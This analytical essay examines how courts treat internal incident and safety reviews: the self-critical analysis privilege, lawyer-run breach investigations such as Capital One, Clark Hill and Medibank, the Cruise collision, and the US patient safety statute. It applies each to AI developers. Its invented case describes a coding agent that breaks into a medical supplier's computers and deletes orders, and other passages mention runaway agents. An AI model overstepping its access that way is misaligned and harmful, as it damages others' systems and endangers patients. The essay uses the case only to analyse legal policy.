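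The usual argument for a privilege is that companies would investigate less candidly without one. In *Block Island*, the party seeking the report pointed out that its opponent had a legal duty to investigate and so would continue to do so. Burroughs answered that a company under such a duty may still lack the incentive to be thorough or candid. This seems right, but the Hugging Face incident is consistent with both arguments, since OpenAI investigated and published without any such privilege but left the decision of 27 June unexplained. The judges on both sides reasoned from incentives and a few examples, without data on how disclosure changes what people say.

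### Decisions since 2015

More recent cases have not settled whether the privilege exists. *Felder v. Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority* (2015), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, arose from the death of a contractor whom a transit employee had allegedly struck with heavy machinery. One judge let the transit authority withhold three safety reports, and a magistrate judge later let it withhold the analysis in a disciplinary memorandum about the employee.

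Courts in that district had sometimes protected a document only if the company showed that it wrote the document after an accident and as part of a mandatory government report. The magistrate judge found that the memorandum met both conditions, but would have protected it even if no law had required it, because it was a critical review of an accident, meant to improve safety. The employer kept its reasoning private, but the estate still received the description of the accident and of the employee's punishment.

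*Block Island* concerned a collision between a lobster boat and a tanker in July 2015. The tanker's owner carried out a root-cause review and said it had disclosed all the facts, including data from the ship's voyage recorder, and withheld only the review's evaluation. In June 2018, Burroughs let the owner withhold the evaluation but required it to hand over any facts and materials the reviewers had considered. She also let the boat's owner ask witnesses for their personal opinions about the cause, as long as the questions did not cover the evaluation in the report.

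Other judges have been dismissive of the privilege. Magistrate Judge Johnston (2017), in *Lund v. City of Rockford*, compared it to the supposedly dead man in *Monty Python and the Holy Grail* who insists that he is still alive, and hoped to end its use for internal investigations by Illinois police. McGuireWoods' *New York City's "Peer Review" Privilege and Alligators in the Sewers* describes *Guzman v. City of New York*, a March 2026 ruling by a federal court in New York on a "morbidity and mortality report" that the city had withheld after a man died by suicide in custody. The court held that the city had lost any peer-review privilege by acting too late, and cited numerous earlier decisions rejecting such claims.

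Organisations sometimes have more success with the protections for lawyers' work. In *Greer v. County of San Diego*, Judge Graber (2025) applied attorney-client privilege to a sheriff's department's reviews of jail deaths. But in *Gavin v. Nordstrom, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that a retailer had not shown that it wrote its incident report only because of litigation.

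Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* reports that most federal appeals courts have refused to adopt the privilege wholesale and have left trial judges to decide case by case. The law firm's article still advises companies to consider claiming the privilege.

### Applying the test to an AI developer

In the invented case from earlier, a coding agent broke into a medical supplier's computers after an engineer had ignored an alert. Suppose the developer's safety team interviews the engineer, studies the logs and writes a report in which it blames the ignored alert on weeks of false alarms. The supplier sues in a federal court that accepts Hall's test, and asks for the report.

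The developer could probably show that this was critical self-analysis. Using outside experts would not necessarily defeat the claim. In *Tice v. American Airlines* (2000), which Foley & Lardner describe, the court protected safety reports that consultants had written for the airline. A report limited to the agent's behaviour would be harder to protect, because it might contain little criticism of the company.

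The developer should also be able to meet the public interest requirement without much difficulty, because deleted medical orders can endanger patients. Its argument would be weaker if the agent had only lost a client's money.

Showing that disclosure would curtail such reviews is much harder. The supplier would reply that the developer had to find the fault to keep selling its product. To answer that, the developer might need sworn evidence that staff had held back in earlier reviews, or that managers had narrowed an inquiry because they expected lawsuits, and few companies would want to give such evidence.

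A developer that publishes its report, as OpenAI did with its technical report, can no longer claim that the text is secret. It might still protect a fuller internal version if it restricts who sees it, but this makes the analysis less useful as a safety measure because other developers cannot learn from it.

If the developer did win on all four points, it could withhold its evaluation of the false alarms, but not the facts. A judge who followed *Granger* closely might also order it to disclose any section that simply states the cause.

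A near-miss review that might have prevented a disaster could lose its protection once the disaster happens. A review of OpenAI's June alert would have looked back at one event, but in a lawsuit over the July break-in it would also be evidence of what the company knew beforehand. Hall and Vinson both thought that claimants should ordinarily have such evidence. Safety tests before a model's release look like the routine reviews that Hall refused to protect at all.

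Many AI claims never reach this test because they rest on state law. California's Evidence Code does not let courts create new privileges, so a developer sued in a California court, as OpenAI has been, could not rely on a judge-made one. Florida's courts cannot create privileges either, although Vinson found that they sometimes refuse disclosure for public policy reasons. Illinois has rejected the privilege, according to a headline on the *Self-Critical Analysis Privilege* page of the law blog Presnell on Privileges.

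Suppose a state attorney general wants the same report. The developer's evidence of self-criticism and confidentiality would be as good as before, but its public-interest argument would be much weaker, because the attorney general also acts for the public and can say that enforcing the law makes AI systems safer. The developer could still argue that disclosure would make future reviews less frank, perhaps more convincingly than before, since employees may fear the state more than they fear a medical supplier. But a court that followed McGowan would not weigh that fear against a valid subpoena.

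McGowan's ruling concerned a federal agency and does not bind state courts, but the same reasoning would apply wherever a legislature has given its attorney general a similarly broad power to demand documents. The developer might have a slightly better chance of protecting the report once the attorney general has sued and is using ordinary discovery, which leaves more to the judge's discretion. If the developer hands over the report without objecting, it will find it harder to argue to the supplier that the report is confidential.

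### What an investigator can promise a witness

When the investigator interviews the engineer two days after the incident, neither knows who will sue, in which court, which version of the test the judge will use, or whether the company will keep the report confidential. The Supreme Court said in *Upjohn* that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all". Burroughs ruled almost three years after the ships collided, and even then gave the tanker's owner ten days to explain whether its report had been confidential. In the San Diego case, lawyers for the injured man and for news organisations already had the jail reviews when the appeals court ruled them privileged. Lindsay and Solbakken argue in *Dispelling Suspicions as to the Existence of the Self-Evaluative Privilege* that the privilege is real, but admit that it has led "a badgered existence" in their own federal circuit.

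A clearer rule would help the company more than the engineer, because the privilege protects evaluations, and "I saw the alert and let the run continue" is a statement of fact. The company also decides whether to claim it, and may prefer to release the report if its best defence is that one careless employee ignored a working alarm. To speak freely, the engineer would need someone with the legal power to do so to promise in advance that the interview itself is protected, and the employer must not be able to waive that protection later.

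## Investigations run through lawyers

Companies that cannot rely on a privilege for self-criticism usually turn to attorney-client privilege and work-product protection, which every US court recognises. An outside law firm hires the technical investigators and passes their findings to the company as part of its legal advice. The practice is best documented in data breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) cites CrowdStrike as reporting that outside counsel directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. CrowdStrike later assisted OpenAI's lawyers as well. Courts have still ordered companies to hand over several reports from breach investigations, and many lawyers now ask investigators to write less down.

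### How lawyers take charge

Attorney-client privilege can cover an outside expert who helps a lawyer understand the client's affairs. The classic example is an accountant who, like a translator, puts a client's financial records into terms the lawyer can use. Privilege does not apply if the company really wanted the expert's own advice, and work-product protection does not cover a document the company would have needed anyway. Lawyers therefore try to set up the investigation as legal work from the start.

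To study how they do this, Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes. They spoke with lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, who reconstruct attacks, but not with companies' general counsel. They reached lawyers at 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, and investigators at 65% of the equivalent cybersecurity firms. Because recording made people uncomfortable, they took notes, and they sent all participants a summary to correct. Interviews like these can show how lawyers work and what reasons they give but, as the researchers acknowledge, cannot establish how common a practice is or prove what causes it.

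In the invented case of the coding agent that deleted a medical supplier's orders, the developer, its outside law firm and a forensic company would usually begin by signing an engagement letter, a three-way contract under which the forensic company answers to the lawyers. The contract also sets the questions to be investigated. If the lawyers mainly want to know whether the supplier has a good claim, the contract may omit the question of why the monitor produced false alarms for weeks. Forensic investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that they were wary of suggesting further tests, and some depend on a few law firms for most of their work.

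Lawyers often choose a forensic company that has never worked for the client, because a court is more likely to treat a regular supplier's work as ordinary business. This can help learning, since a newcomer has no earlier mistakes of its own to play down. But the newcomer has to learn the client's systems during an emergency. This would probably be an especially serious problem for an AI developer, because few outsiders know how an unreleased model and its test environment behave.

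During the investigation, technicians can usually exchange routine requests directly. The lawyers join any conversation about mistakes or weaknesses, and prefer to have it by phone. Their reasonable argument is that early theories are often wrong. In one breach, a chief executive blamed the IT director's hacked computer until timestamps showed the attack had begun earlier. However, one investigator warned that short-lived evidence can disappear while people wait for a lawyer, and later analysts have no record of which theories the team rejected or why.

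The lawyers also limit who hears the conclusions, often to a few senior decision-makers. Employees who knew the systems best often had to leave calls after giving their information. In the invented case, the engineers who watch the same monitor every night might never learn why their colleague ignored it.

### Three US rulings

The bank Capital One already had a contract with the cybersecurity company Mandiant when it discovered a breach in July 2019. It hired a law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, and four days later all three signed a letter under which Mandiant would work for the lawyers. Mandiant sent its report first to Debevoise, and copies later reached about 50 employees, the board, four regulators and the bank's accountant.

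In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia accepted that the bank had good reason to expect lawsuits, but also asked whether Mandiant would have written much the same report without them. The court decided this question on the fact that the letter engaging Mandiant described the same services as the existing contract. The report's wide circulation confirmed that the bank needed it for business and regulatory reasons. Capital One objected that the ruling would push companies to hire unfamiliar investigators or to stop keeping any on standby. The court answered that companies could use different suppliers, different scopes of work or separate teams.

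Hackers attacked the law firm Clark Hill in September 2017, and a client's confidential information became public. The firm said that its usual security supplier, eSentire, had investigated for business purposes, while a separate team from the consultancy Duff & Phelps had investigated for the firm's outside lawyers. Judge Boasberg (2021), in *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al*, found little evidence of two investigations. eSentire had produced no findings about the cause, and its work seemed to stop just as Duff & Phelps began. Clark Hill had also told the client in written answers that its understanding of the attack came solely from its lawyers and their consultants. The Duff & Phelps report was therefore the only full account, and Clark Hill had shared it with its own IT staff and the FBI. The report also contained pages of security recommendations, which Boasberg treated as a sign that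 the firm had wanted cybersecurity expertise rather than legal advice.

Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, received two security alerts on 29 May 2019. It hired lawyers that day, and they hired the consultancy Kroll the next. In *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021), the US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania ordered the company to produce Kroll's report, mainly because of the contract's wording. Under the contract, Kroll was to find out whether anyone had compromised sensitive data, and the court reasoned that the company could not have believed a lawsuit would follow before it knew the answer. The executive who signed the contract had also testified that he was not thinking about lawsuits at the time.

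On that reasoning, an AI developer would get the least protection for promptly investigating an ambiguous alert, such as the one OpenAI's on-call staff received on 27 June. Yet such an investigation is the most likely to prevent a disaster. Waiting until somebody threatens to sue would strengthen the work-product claim but make the investigation less useful.

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2021) points out that other US courts have protected such reports. The retailer Target won protection for its report in 2015 because it had run a separate, unprivileged investigation into how its breach happened. In a 2017 case, the credit reporting company Experian kept its full report from the staff responding to the breach, and the court took this as evidence that the report was prepared for the litigation. A company can therefore strengthen its legal position by withholding the findings from the people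 who would use them to fix the problem.

Squire Patton Boggs' *3 Ways to Shield Cyber Reports After Clark Hill Breach Ruling* (2021) advises companies to consider two investigations, one privileged and one for business purposes. This reverses the arrangement that supporters of a protected safety track want, because the investigation meant for learning is open to claimants while the one that prepares the company's defence is secret. Dual investigations also seem to be rare. The vast majority of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed denied that the practice was common, and Target had run one because the payment card companies required an independent inquiry.

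### Optus and Medibank

Australian courts ask whether obtaining legal advice or preparing for litigation was the dominant purpose of a document. Optus, a telecommunications company, suffered an attack in September 2022 that may have exposed the data of up to 9.5 million customers. Its general counsel expected regulators and class actions to follow, and wanted the company's outside lawyers to engage the consultancy Deloitte. But on 3 October Optus announced that Deloitte would conduct an independent review, which Optus's chief executive had recommended, and said the review would help prevent another attack. The announcement did not mention legal advice, and Deloitte started work before the lawyers had a contract with it.

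In *Robertson v Singtel Optus Pty Ltd*, Justice Beach (2023) accepted that legal risk was at the front of Kusalic's mind but found that Optus had several purposes and had not proved which was dominant. An appeal court agreed in 2024, explaining that Kusalic's own purpose was only part of the evidence (passage reproduced on the website of Maurice Blackburn, a law firm that brings class actions).

The health insurer Medibank, attacked in the same period, had a more carefully drafted engagement letter, in which its lawyers wrote that Deloitte's dominant purpose was to assist them. Deloitte produced three reports, including one called "Root Cause Analysis". In March 2026, the court refused Medibank permission to appeal against a ruling that none of the three was privileged (Wigney, Lee and Hespe, 2026, *Medibank Private Limited v McClure*). Medibank had told the stock exchange it was commissioning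 the review "to ensure that we learn from this event". It had also shown the draft terms to the financial regulator, which proposed changes, including on the root cause. The trial judge had accepted the executives' evidence that they wanted legal advice, but had to weigh it against everything else the company had said and done.

Clifford Chance's *Legal Professional Privilege and Investigation Reports after Medibank v McClure* (2026) warns companies that neither labels nor the involvement of outside lawyers will settle whether a report is privileged. Narrower work can still qualify. Medibank's claim failed for Deloitte's three wider-ranging reports, according to Allens' *Mixed results in Medibank class action on privilege claims over investigation reports* (2025). An AI developer that announces a review to reassure the public would face the same difficulty as Optus and Medibank, because the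 announcement would be evidence of a purpose other than legal advice.

A report does not become public when a company loses its privilege claim. Capital One had to produce Mandiant's report under a protective order, and Medibank's *2022 cybercrime event* says that the class-action claimants will receive Deloitte's report under an agreed confidentiality regime. The claimants gain evidence, but other companies with the same weakness still learn nothing from these reports.

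### Reports that nobody writes

A company cannot be ordered to produce a report that does not exist. Of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed, none always encouraged forensic companies to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One said that about 75% of cases ended with a written report before the Capital One ruling, and at most 25% did afterwards. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". These are recollections rather than counts, but investigators also said that reports had become less common.

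When investigators do write a report, the lawyers usually help draft it. One described the instructions as "no adjectives, no adverbs". An investigator recalled two or three days of argument because the lawyers did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable.

Lawyers are especially wary of written recommendations. If an investigator proposes nine improvements and the client makes three, a claimant in the next lawsuit can point to the other six. Recommendations can also undermine the claim of privilege, as they did for Clark Hill. Many lawyers therefore pass them on orally or summarise them in their own memos. Investigators complained that lawyers made mistakes when they did this, and that some advice cannot be given orally. One gave the example of 7,000 internet addresses that a client might need to block. Without a document, new staff cannot check what their predecessors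 agreed to do, and the IT department has less to show managers when it asks for money.

The reports that do get written also include too few of the worst failures. Several lawyers said they were more likely to order a report when the client's security had been good, and less likely when it had been very poor or a lawsuit was probable. One would commission a full report if the incident had affected nobody, since no outsider would ever ask for it. Insurers could compare incidents across many companies, but they almost never receive anything in writing. A broker said some lawyers would not even let insurers photograph their slides.

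Legal privilege is harder to claim for tests done before an incident, so some lawyers tone down the written results. They object to red "high-risk" labels, and one told a security team to leave a terrible assessment as a draft. But most interviewees doubted that the lack of privilege stops companies from testing, because preventing an attack matters more than avoiding a damaging document. The same incentives apply to safety tests of AI models. A developer would probably still run the tests, but might describe a dangerous result more mildly than its engineers would like.

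Fear of disclosure may not be the only cause. Some interviewees suggested that law firms specialising in breaches exaggerate the importance of privilege to keep control of the work, and many insurance policies give a hotline number that connects the customer directly to a law firm. Even so, the lawyers' explanations closely match the rulings, and they are the best evidence so far that exposure to lawsuits changes what investigators write. The evidence is much weaker on whether witnesses hold back.

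### The Cruise collision

The best-known AI example began on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise employees met regulators the next day and played video of the collision, but did not point out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

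The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise had dealt with the authorities, while Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the technical causes. Exponent found that the car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, which led it to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents and found that over 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with regulators. Staff had relied on the video to show the dragging instead of describing it themselves, although a poor internet connection had interrupted the video. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that employees had set out to deceive the regulators.

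Cruise published both analyses in January 2024. Together they explained managers' decisions as well as the machine's behaviour, which the outside review of the Hugging Face incident did not attempt. So an investigation run by lawyers can produce a detailed public account when the company has a strong reason to want one. Cruise needed to regain its permits and the public's trust, and a company in a better position might have kept the same findings private.

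The inquiry did little to protect individuals or to avert penalties. Cruise dismissed nine senior managers in December 2023, after an initial analysis of the collision and the company's response. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency over incomplete disclosure. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation. Keeping the lawyers' analysis privileged would not have removed Cruise's duty to report the dragging.

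### Why companies still need the lawyers

A company needs legal advice after a serious incident, and its lawyers need the facts to give good advice. They may have to decide within days which customers and regulators to notify and what evidence to preserve. Kusalic told the Australian court that Optus needed an outside investigation for this reason, and because he did not want its security staff "marking their own work".

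Lawyers can also get cooperation that an invited reviewer may not. An employer can generally instruct its staff to speak to its lawyers and discipline those who refuse. Quinn Emanuel interviewed far more people than METR did at OpenAI, although METR had far less time and a narrower task. This power is more reliable for getting staff to attend interviews than for getting them to speak candidly, since the employer may use their answers to dismiss them. Lawyers can sometimes help get security problems fixed too. One told Schwarcz and colleagues about presenting security recommendations at a client's board meeting, where the threat of legal liability can persuade directors to pay for them.

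These are good reasons for lawyers to have full access to an investigation and to advise on it in private, but they do not explain why engineers should lose a written account of the failure to keep it from claimants. Schwarcz and colleagues propose that the law protect material from the response to an incident whether or not a lawyer commissioned it, and that companies in return be required to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. Investigators could then write down what went wrong and how to fix it without weakening the company's claim to confidentiality, and claimants could find out what happened without relying on a mistake in the engagement letter.

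## The patient safety statute: how it protects analysis but not records

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives US hospitals a protection close to the one Schwarcz and colleagues propose for data breaches. A hospital can write down what went wrong in a patient's care, and why, without having a lawyer commission the work and without creating evidence for a lawsuit. The patient can still obtain the medical record and other documents that the hospital would have kept anyway. Hospitals and patients have fought in court ever since over which documents are protected.

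Congress was responding to the Institute of Medicine's 1999 report on medical errors, which called for a national system of reporting and learning. The Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), which sets out the government's detailed rules, describes the resulting programme as voluntary. Hospitals and other providers send accounts of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses reports from many providers and sends back advice. These organisations get no federal money for the work. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), keeps the official list of them. To stay on it, an organisation needs contracts with more than one provider and cannot be a health insurer.

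### One fall and the papers it produced

On 2 May 2022, Marietta Jones fell while walking to the bathroom with one caregiver at a Baptist Health hospital in Paducah, Kentucky, where doctors were treating her for symptoms of liver disease. The next day staff discovered that she had broken her hip, which required surgery. She has no memory of the fall because her illness had affected her mental state. She sued for negligence and asked for all incident reports about the fall. In *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025), the Kentucky Supreme Court decided which of the hospital's papers she could have, in an opinion by Justice Bisig.

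Jones was entitled to her medical chart, because the Act never protects a patient's medical record, billing and discharge information, or any other original record. But the trial judge found nothing in the chart about where or how she fell, her injury, the surgery or her care after the fall. The Act does not require anyone to make such records.

Staff had also written an eight-page incident report on the day of the fall. The hospital's director of patient safety swore that they had prepared it for a patient safety organisation and sent it there. Bisig still ordered the hospital to release it. A Kentucky regulation requires hospitals to track incidents, and the hospital's own policy on falls required nurses to complete this type of report before the end of their shift, so the hospital would have needed the report even if patient safety organisations did not exist.

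The report led to a 40-page root-cause analysis, with a detailed study of how staff had cared for Jones, suggestions for improvement and "key takeaways". The trial judge would have let the hospital black out the analytical parts but would have made it hand over the facts about the fall, since Jones could not find them in her chart. Bisig disagreed and protected all 40 pages. She reasoned that the Act protects whole documents and has no exception for the facts inside them, even when a patient needs those facts in court. This protection is much stronger than the court-made privilege for self-criticism, under which a company usually has to hand over the factual parts of its review.

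The hospital then sent the root-cause analysis to its patient safety organisation. The Act also protects any analysis the organisation produces itself, and generally prevents litigants from forcing it to disclose what it has collected. The organisation can compare one fall with similar falls elsewhere and advise all its members. To share a lesson more widely, it can remove the details that identify the patient, the hospital and the staff. Once it discloses this anonymous version, the Act no longer protects that version, so anyone can read and use it.

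### Two routes to protection

The legal name for the protected material is patient safety work product. It can be data, a report, a memo, an analysis, or a written or spoken statement, as long as it could help make care safer or better. It is unrelated to lawyers' work product, and material can qualify even if no one expects a lawsuit.

A hospital can protect such material through the reporting route by preparing it for a patient safety organisation and then sending it. Jones's root-cause analysis qualified this way.

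The deliberations route lets a hospital protect material that it never sends. It covers the deliberations and analysis of a "patient safety evaluation system", the Act's name for the process of collecting, managing and analysing information for reporting to a patient safety organisation. It also covers anything that would reveal that the hospital made a report. Suppose a review team considers ten possible causes of a patient's fall and reports the two it believes. Without this route, the patient's lawyer could ask for the team's notes on the other eight.

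Neither route protects information that the hospital "collected, maintained, or developed separately" from its safety evaluation system, and sending a copy to a patient safety organisation does not protect it. Governments can still require hospitals to keep records and report accidents. The Act also lets anyone else analyse the same event, so a regulator or a patient's own expert can use the original records to work out the cause independently.

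### Who can see protected material

The U.S. Code's *§ 299b–22* makes protected material both privileged and confidential. The privilege shields it from subpoenas, discovery and freedom-of-information requests, and keeps it out of evidence in civil, criminal and professional disciplinary cases. Everyone who holds the material must keep it confidential, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses an identifiable version faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per disclosure.

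The main exceptions are narrow:

| Who can receive the material | On what condition | What protection remains |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal court | A judge reads it privately and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere | Privilege, but not confidentiality |
| Police or prosecutors | The person disclosing it reasonably believes they need it to enforce criminal law | Both |
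| The Food and Drug Administration | It concerns a product or activity that the agency regulates | Both |
| The body that accredits the hospital | The hospital chooses to share it | Both |
| Researchers | HHS has approved or funded the project, and privacy rules for health data allow it | Both |
| A court hearing an employee's claim of retaliation for reporting | The claim requires it | Both |
| Anyone | Every provider identified in it agrees | Both |
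| Anyone | Nobody can identify the providers or patients from it | Neither |

An injured patient who is suing has no exception, even for the kind of substantial need that can overcome lawyers' work-product protection.

The Act also changes the usual rules on waiver. A hospital that shows its analysis of a faulty pump to the Food and Drug Administration does not lose its privilege against the patient's family. But the Eleventh Circuit warned in *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc.* (2024) that a hospital may waive the privilege if it cites parts of its protected files to defend itself.

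The statute only partly protects staff who report. An employer may not dismiss them or refuse them promotion for reporting in good faith, and an employee treated this way can sue for reinstatement and back pay. Individual doctors and other practitioners count as providers, so a hospital ordinarily needs their agreement before it gives outsiders a document that identifies them. But the 2008 rules, as the Eleventh Circuit quotes them, let a hospital use protected material internally "for any purpose", including discipline. If a nurse reports having left a patient unattended, the hospital may not punish the nurse for reporting it, but can perhaps still do so for leaving the patient.

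The Act covers licensed healthcare providers and any others that HHS adds by regulation, so an AI developer cannot use it for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. A similar law for AI would treat the invented case of the ignored alert differently than the court-made privilege does. The supplier could still get the original records and question the engineer under oath. But it could not get a record of the engineer's statement to investigators, "I saw the alert and let the run continue", even though the statement is factual. The developer could read the interview and might be able to dismiss the engineer for what the engineer said in it.

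### The fight over "sole purpose"

Most disputes concern incident reports, which hospitals use for several purposes. A nurse fills in one electronic form after an accident, and managers may use it to repair equipment, satisfy a state inspector, review a doctor's work and inform a patient safety organisation. Judges disagree about whether the form is still protected when the hospital uses it for more than informing the patient safety organisation.

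Two state supreme courts interpreted the Act narrowly early on. A university hospital argued before the Kentucky Supreme Court (2014) that the only report written after the incident was in its patient safety evaluation system and that a claimant could not have it. The court held that the Act does not protect reports a hospital creates to comply with state law. Florida's highest court reached a similar conclusion in 2017 about reports of "adverse medical incidents", which the state's constitution entitles patients to see. In its petition to the U.S. Supreme Court, Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) objected that states could now override Congress's definition of protected material. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear either case.

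In 2016 HHS tried to clarify the boundary by issuing guidance that the Act does not protect information a hospital prepares to meet a government health regulator's requirements. The department suggested storing material for the safety evaluation system separately from records that other laws require. This is sensible advice, but in a small chart the department also described protected material as information prepared "solely" for reporting to a patient safety organisation. If judges took that word literally, a hospital could lose protection by using its own analysis to retrain staff.

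The Kentucky court used similar language that year in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse*, which began when a man whose wife had died after surgery asked for the hospital's incident reports and root-cause analyses. The court cancelled an order to release documents and sent the case back to the trial judge. It held that the Act protects documents that a hospital makes solely to report to a patient safety organisation. It also held that if the hospital meets its state obligations with separate documents, judges have no reason to look inside its safety evaluation system.

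The federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama rejected the "sole purpose" test in *BayCare*. Tara Loux, a surgeon whom BayCare had dismissed after surgical errors, was suing it for discrimination. She asked for its referral logs and "quality files" to show that it had kept other doctors who had made mistakes. When a patient's complaint raised a safety concern, a coordinator opened a quality file, described the event, asked department heads whether the care had been adequate and recorded any remedy. The coordinator then decided whether the matter was serious enough to pass to the department that sends reports to a patient safety organisation. BayCare filed state-required reports through a different system.

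The trial judge ordered BayCare to release the files because BayCare also used them for internal safety analysis and for reviews of doctors. The Eleventh Circuit held that this was the wrong test. Nothing in the Act limits a document to one purpose, and the 2016 guidance, which is not binding, contradicted the department's 2008 rules on this point. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the files were privileged. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024), the trial judge then read them privately and ruled in July that Loux could not have them.

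In March 2026, the North Carolina Court of Appeals declined to follow *BayCare* in *McGehee v. Farber*. Tony McGehee went to UNC Medical Center in August 2021 with a suspected tear in the wall of his aorta. Several scans indicated a tear, but his doctors discharged him, and his heart stopped the next morning. His widow asked for the hospital's incident report, which the hospital had sent to its patient safety organisation. The court ordered the report's release because the hospital had not shown that it created the report for that organisation. UNC's policy described using such reports for routine improvement across the hospital. The court held that a hospital cannot protect ordinary internal documents "merely by routing them through their patient safety evaluation system".

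The judges fairly pointed out that *BayCare* was about the deliberations route, while UNC relied mainly on the reporting route. Their treatment of the deliberations route is harder to defend. They held that the report did not qualify because it analysed McGehee's condition and treatment, and so did not contain the deliberations or analysis of a safety evaluation system. Almost any useful review of a medical error analyses a patient's treatment, so the deliberations route would protect very little if other courts followed this reasoning.

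*Health Providers Petition Supreme Court to Hear Discovery Issue* (NC Chamber, July 2026) reports that the providers have asked the state's highest court to reverse the decision. The Chamber, a business group, warns that the ruling makes North Carolina an outlier and could deter candid reviews. The outlier claim is too strong, since courts in other states have also released incident reports that hospitals tried to protect.

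In *Adams v. Bassett Healthcare Network* (2026), the New York Appellate Division ordered Bassett to release two reports to Richard Adams, a nursing assistant on a secure psychiatric unit who claimed he had been dismissed for complaining about unsafe conditions. Adams had written one of the reports himself, and a security worker had written the other after the incident that led to his dismissal. A vice president had described the reporting system in general terms, but nothing showed that either report had reached a patient safety organisation. The confidentiality statement printed on each form did not protect the reports.

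Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division's First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026), a law firm's commentary, predicts many more such rulings as hospitals join the programme. The decision was narrow. Bassett lost for lack of proof, and the judges did not decide whether Adams could have seen the reports if a patient safety organisation had received them. They also doubted that the Act applied to his state-law claim.

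The outcome of a case can depend on the state where the accident happened. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Hospital's Slip & Fall Report Protected From Discovery* (2023) describes how a Florida appeals court let Shands Teaching Hospital withhold a report on a visitor's slip and fall. Two years later, Jones obtained the report on her own fall in Kentucky. In *Tallahassee Memorial v. Wiles*, the same Florida court, the First District Court of Appeal, also let the federal Act prevail over patients' constitutional right to incident records. The law firm Post & Schell explains that the majority gave priority to federal law where a hospital cannot obey both it and the state constitution, while a dissenting judge applied the "sole purpose" test.

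The courts disagree less about other documents. They generally release records that a hospital had to keep for the state. The decisions in *Kitchen* and *BayCare* support protecting a hospital's later analysis if the hospital can prove how it made and used the document. Courts disagree most about the account that staff write within hours of the event, when they remember it best. An AI developer would have the same difficulty with an incident ticket that its on-call staff used to contain a runaway agent, inform managers and start a safety review.

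### What hospitals say they have gained

The best evidence of the programme's benefits is a survey by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) surveyed a random sample of 600 general hospitals, of which 474 replied. It estimated that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 97% found the work valuable, and 80% said feedback had helped them prevent further harm. One hospital found and fixed a malfunctioning device after its organisation alerted members to the fault.

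Legal protection was very important to 83% of participating hospitals when they decided to join, and slightly more cited the chance to learn from the analysis. Members also valued "safe tables", confidential meetings at which staff from several hospitals discuss their own accidents. One organisation said that its membership had quadrupled since it began holding them, and that providers who hesitate to submit reports "will talk in a protected environment".

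These are the opinions of hospitals that chose to join, and the office did not check them against injury rates. About 63% of participants believed that the feedback had produced a measurable improvement, but the survey did not test whether it had. The survey did show that many hospitals found the programme useful enough to take part, though no law required it.

Uncertainty about the law reduced these benefits. More than half of participating hospitals had trouble working out what material was protected. Among hospitals that did not participate, nearly three-quarters cited doubts about data protection as a reason, although almost all of them also thought the programme duplicated other safety work. One patient safety organisation told the office that some Florida hospitals had held back from reporting because of the court cases there.

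HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the programme had helped individual hospitals and regions but had not delivered learning across the country. OIG's earlier studies found that 27% of hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, suffered harm in 2008, and 25% did in 2018. Patient safety organisations began work at about the start of that period. The figures do not show what would have happened without these organisations, but they rule out the large fall in injuries that the Act's supporters hoped for.

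Hospitals also fail to notice many injuries. The office found that their reporting systems had missed 49% of the harm it identified among Medicare patients. ADvancing States' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a summary of that study, adds that hospitals did not investigate every event they recorded. A privilege cannot help anyone learn from an accident that nobody reports, and fear of lawsuits is only one possible reason for not reporting. Staff may not recognise an injury as preventable, or may not have time to fill in the form.

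### A national database with few contributors

Congress wanted the lessons shared beyond each organisation's members, so the Act required HHS to set up a network of databases for combining anonymous reports, looking for national patterns and publishing the results. A contractor was ready to receive reports in 2012, but AHRQ did not open the public website until June 2019, partly because removing identifying details also removed much of what made the reports useful.

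By 2019 the contractor had received 1.8 million records, 87% of them from three organisations. Participation remained low, and in 2022 only three organisations contributed, sending a total of 200,110 reports. One organisation that spoke to the HHS OIG collects about 500,000 reports a year.

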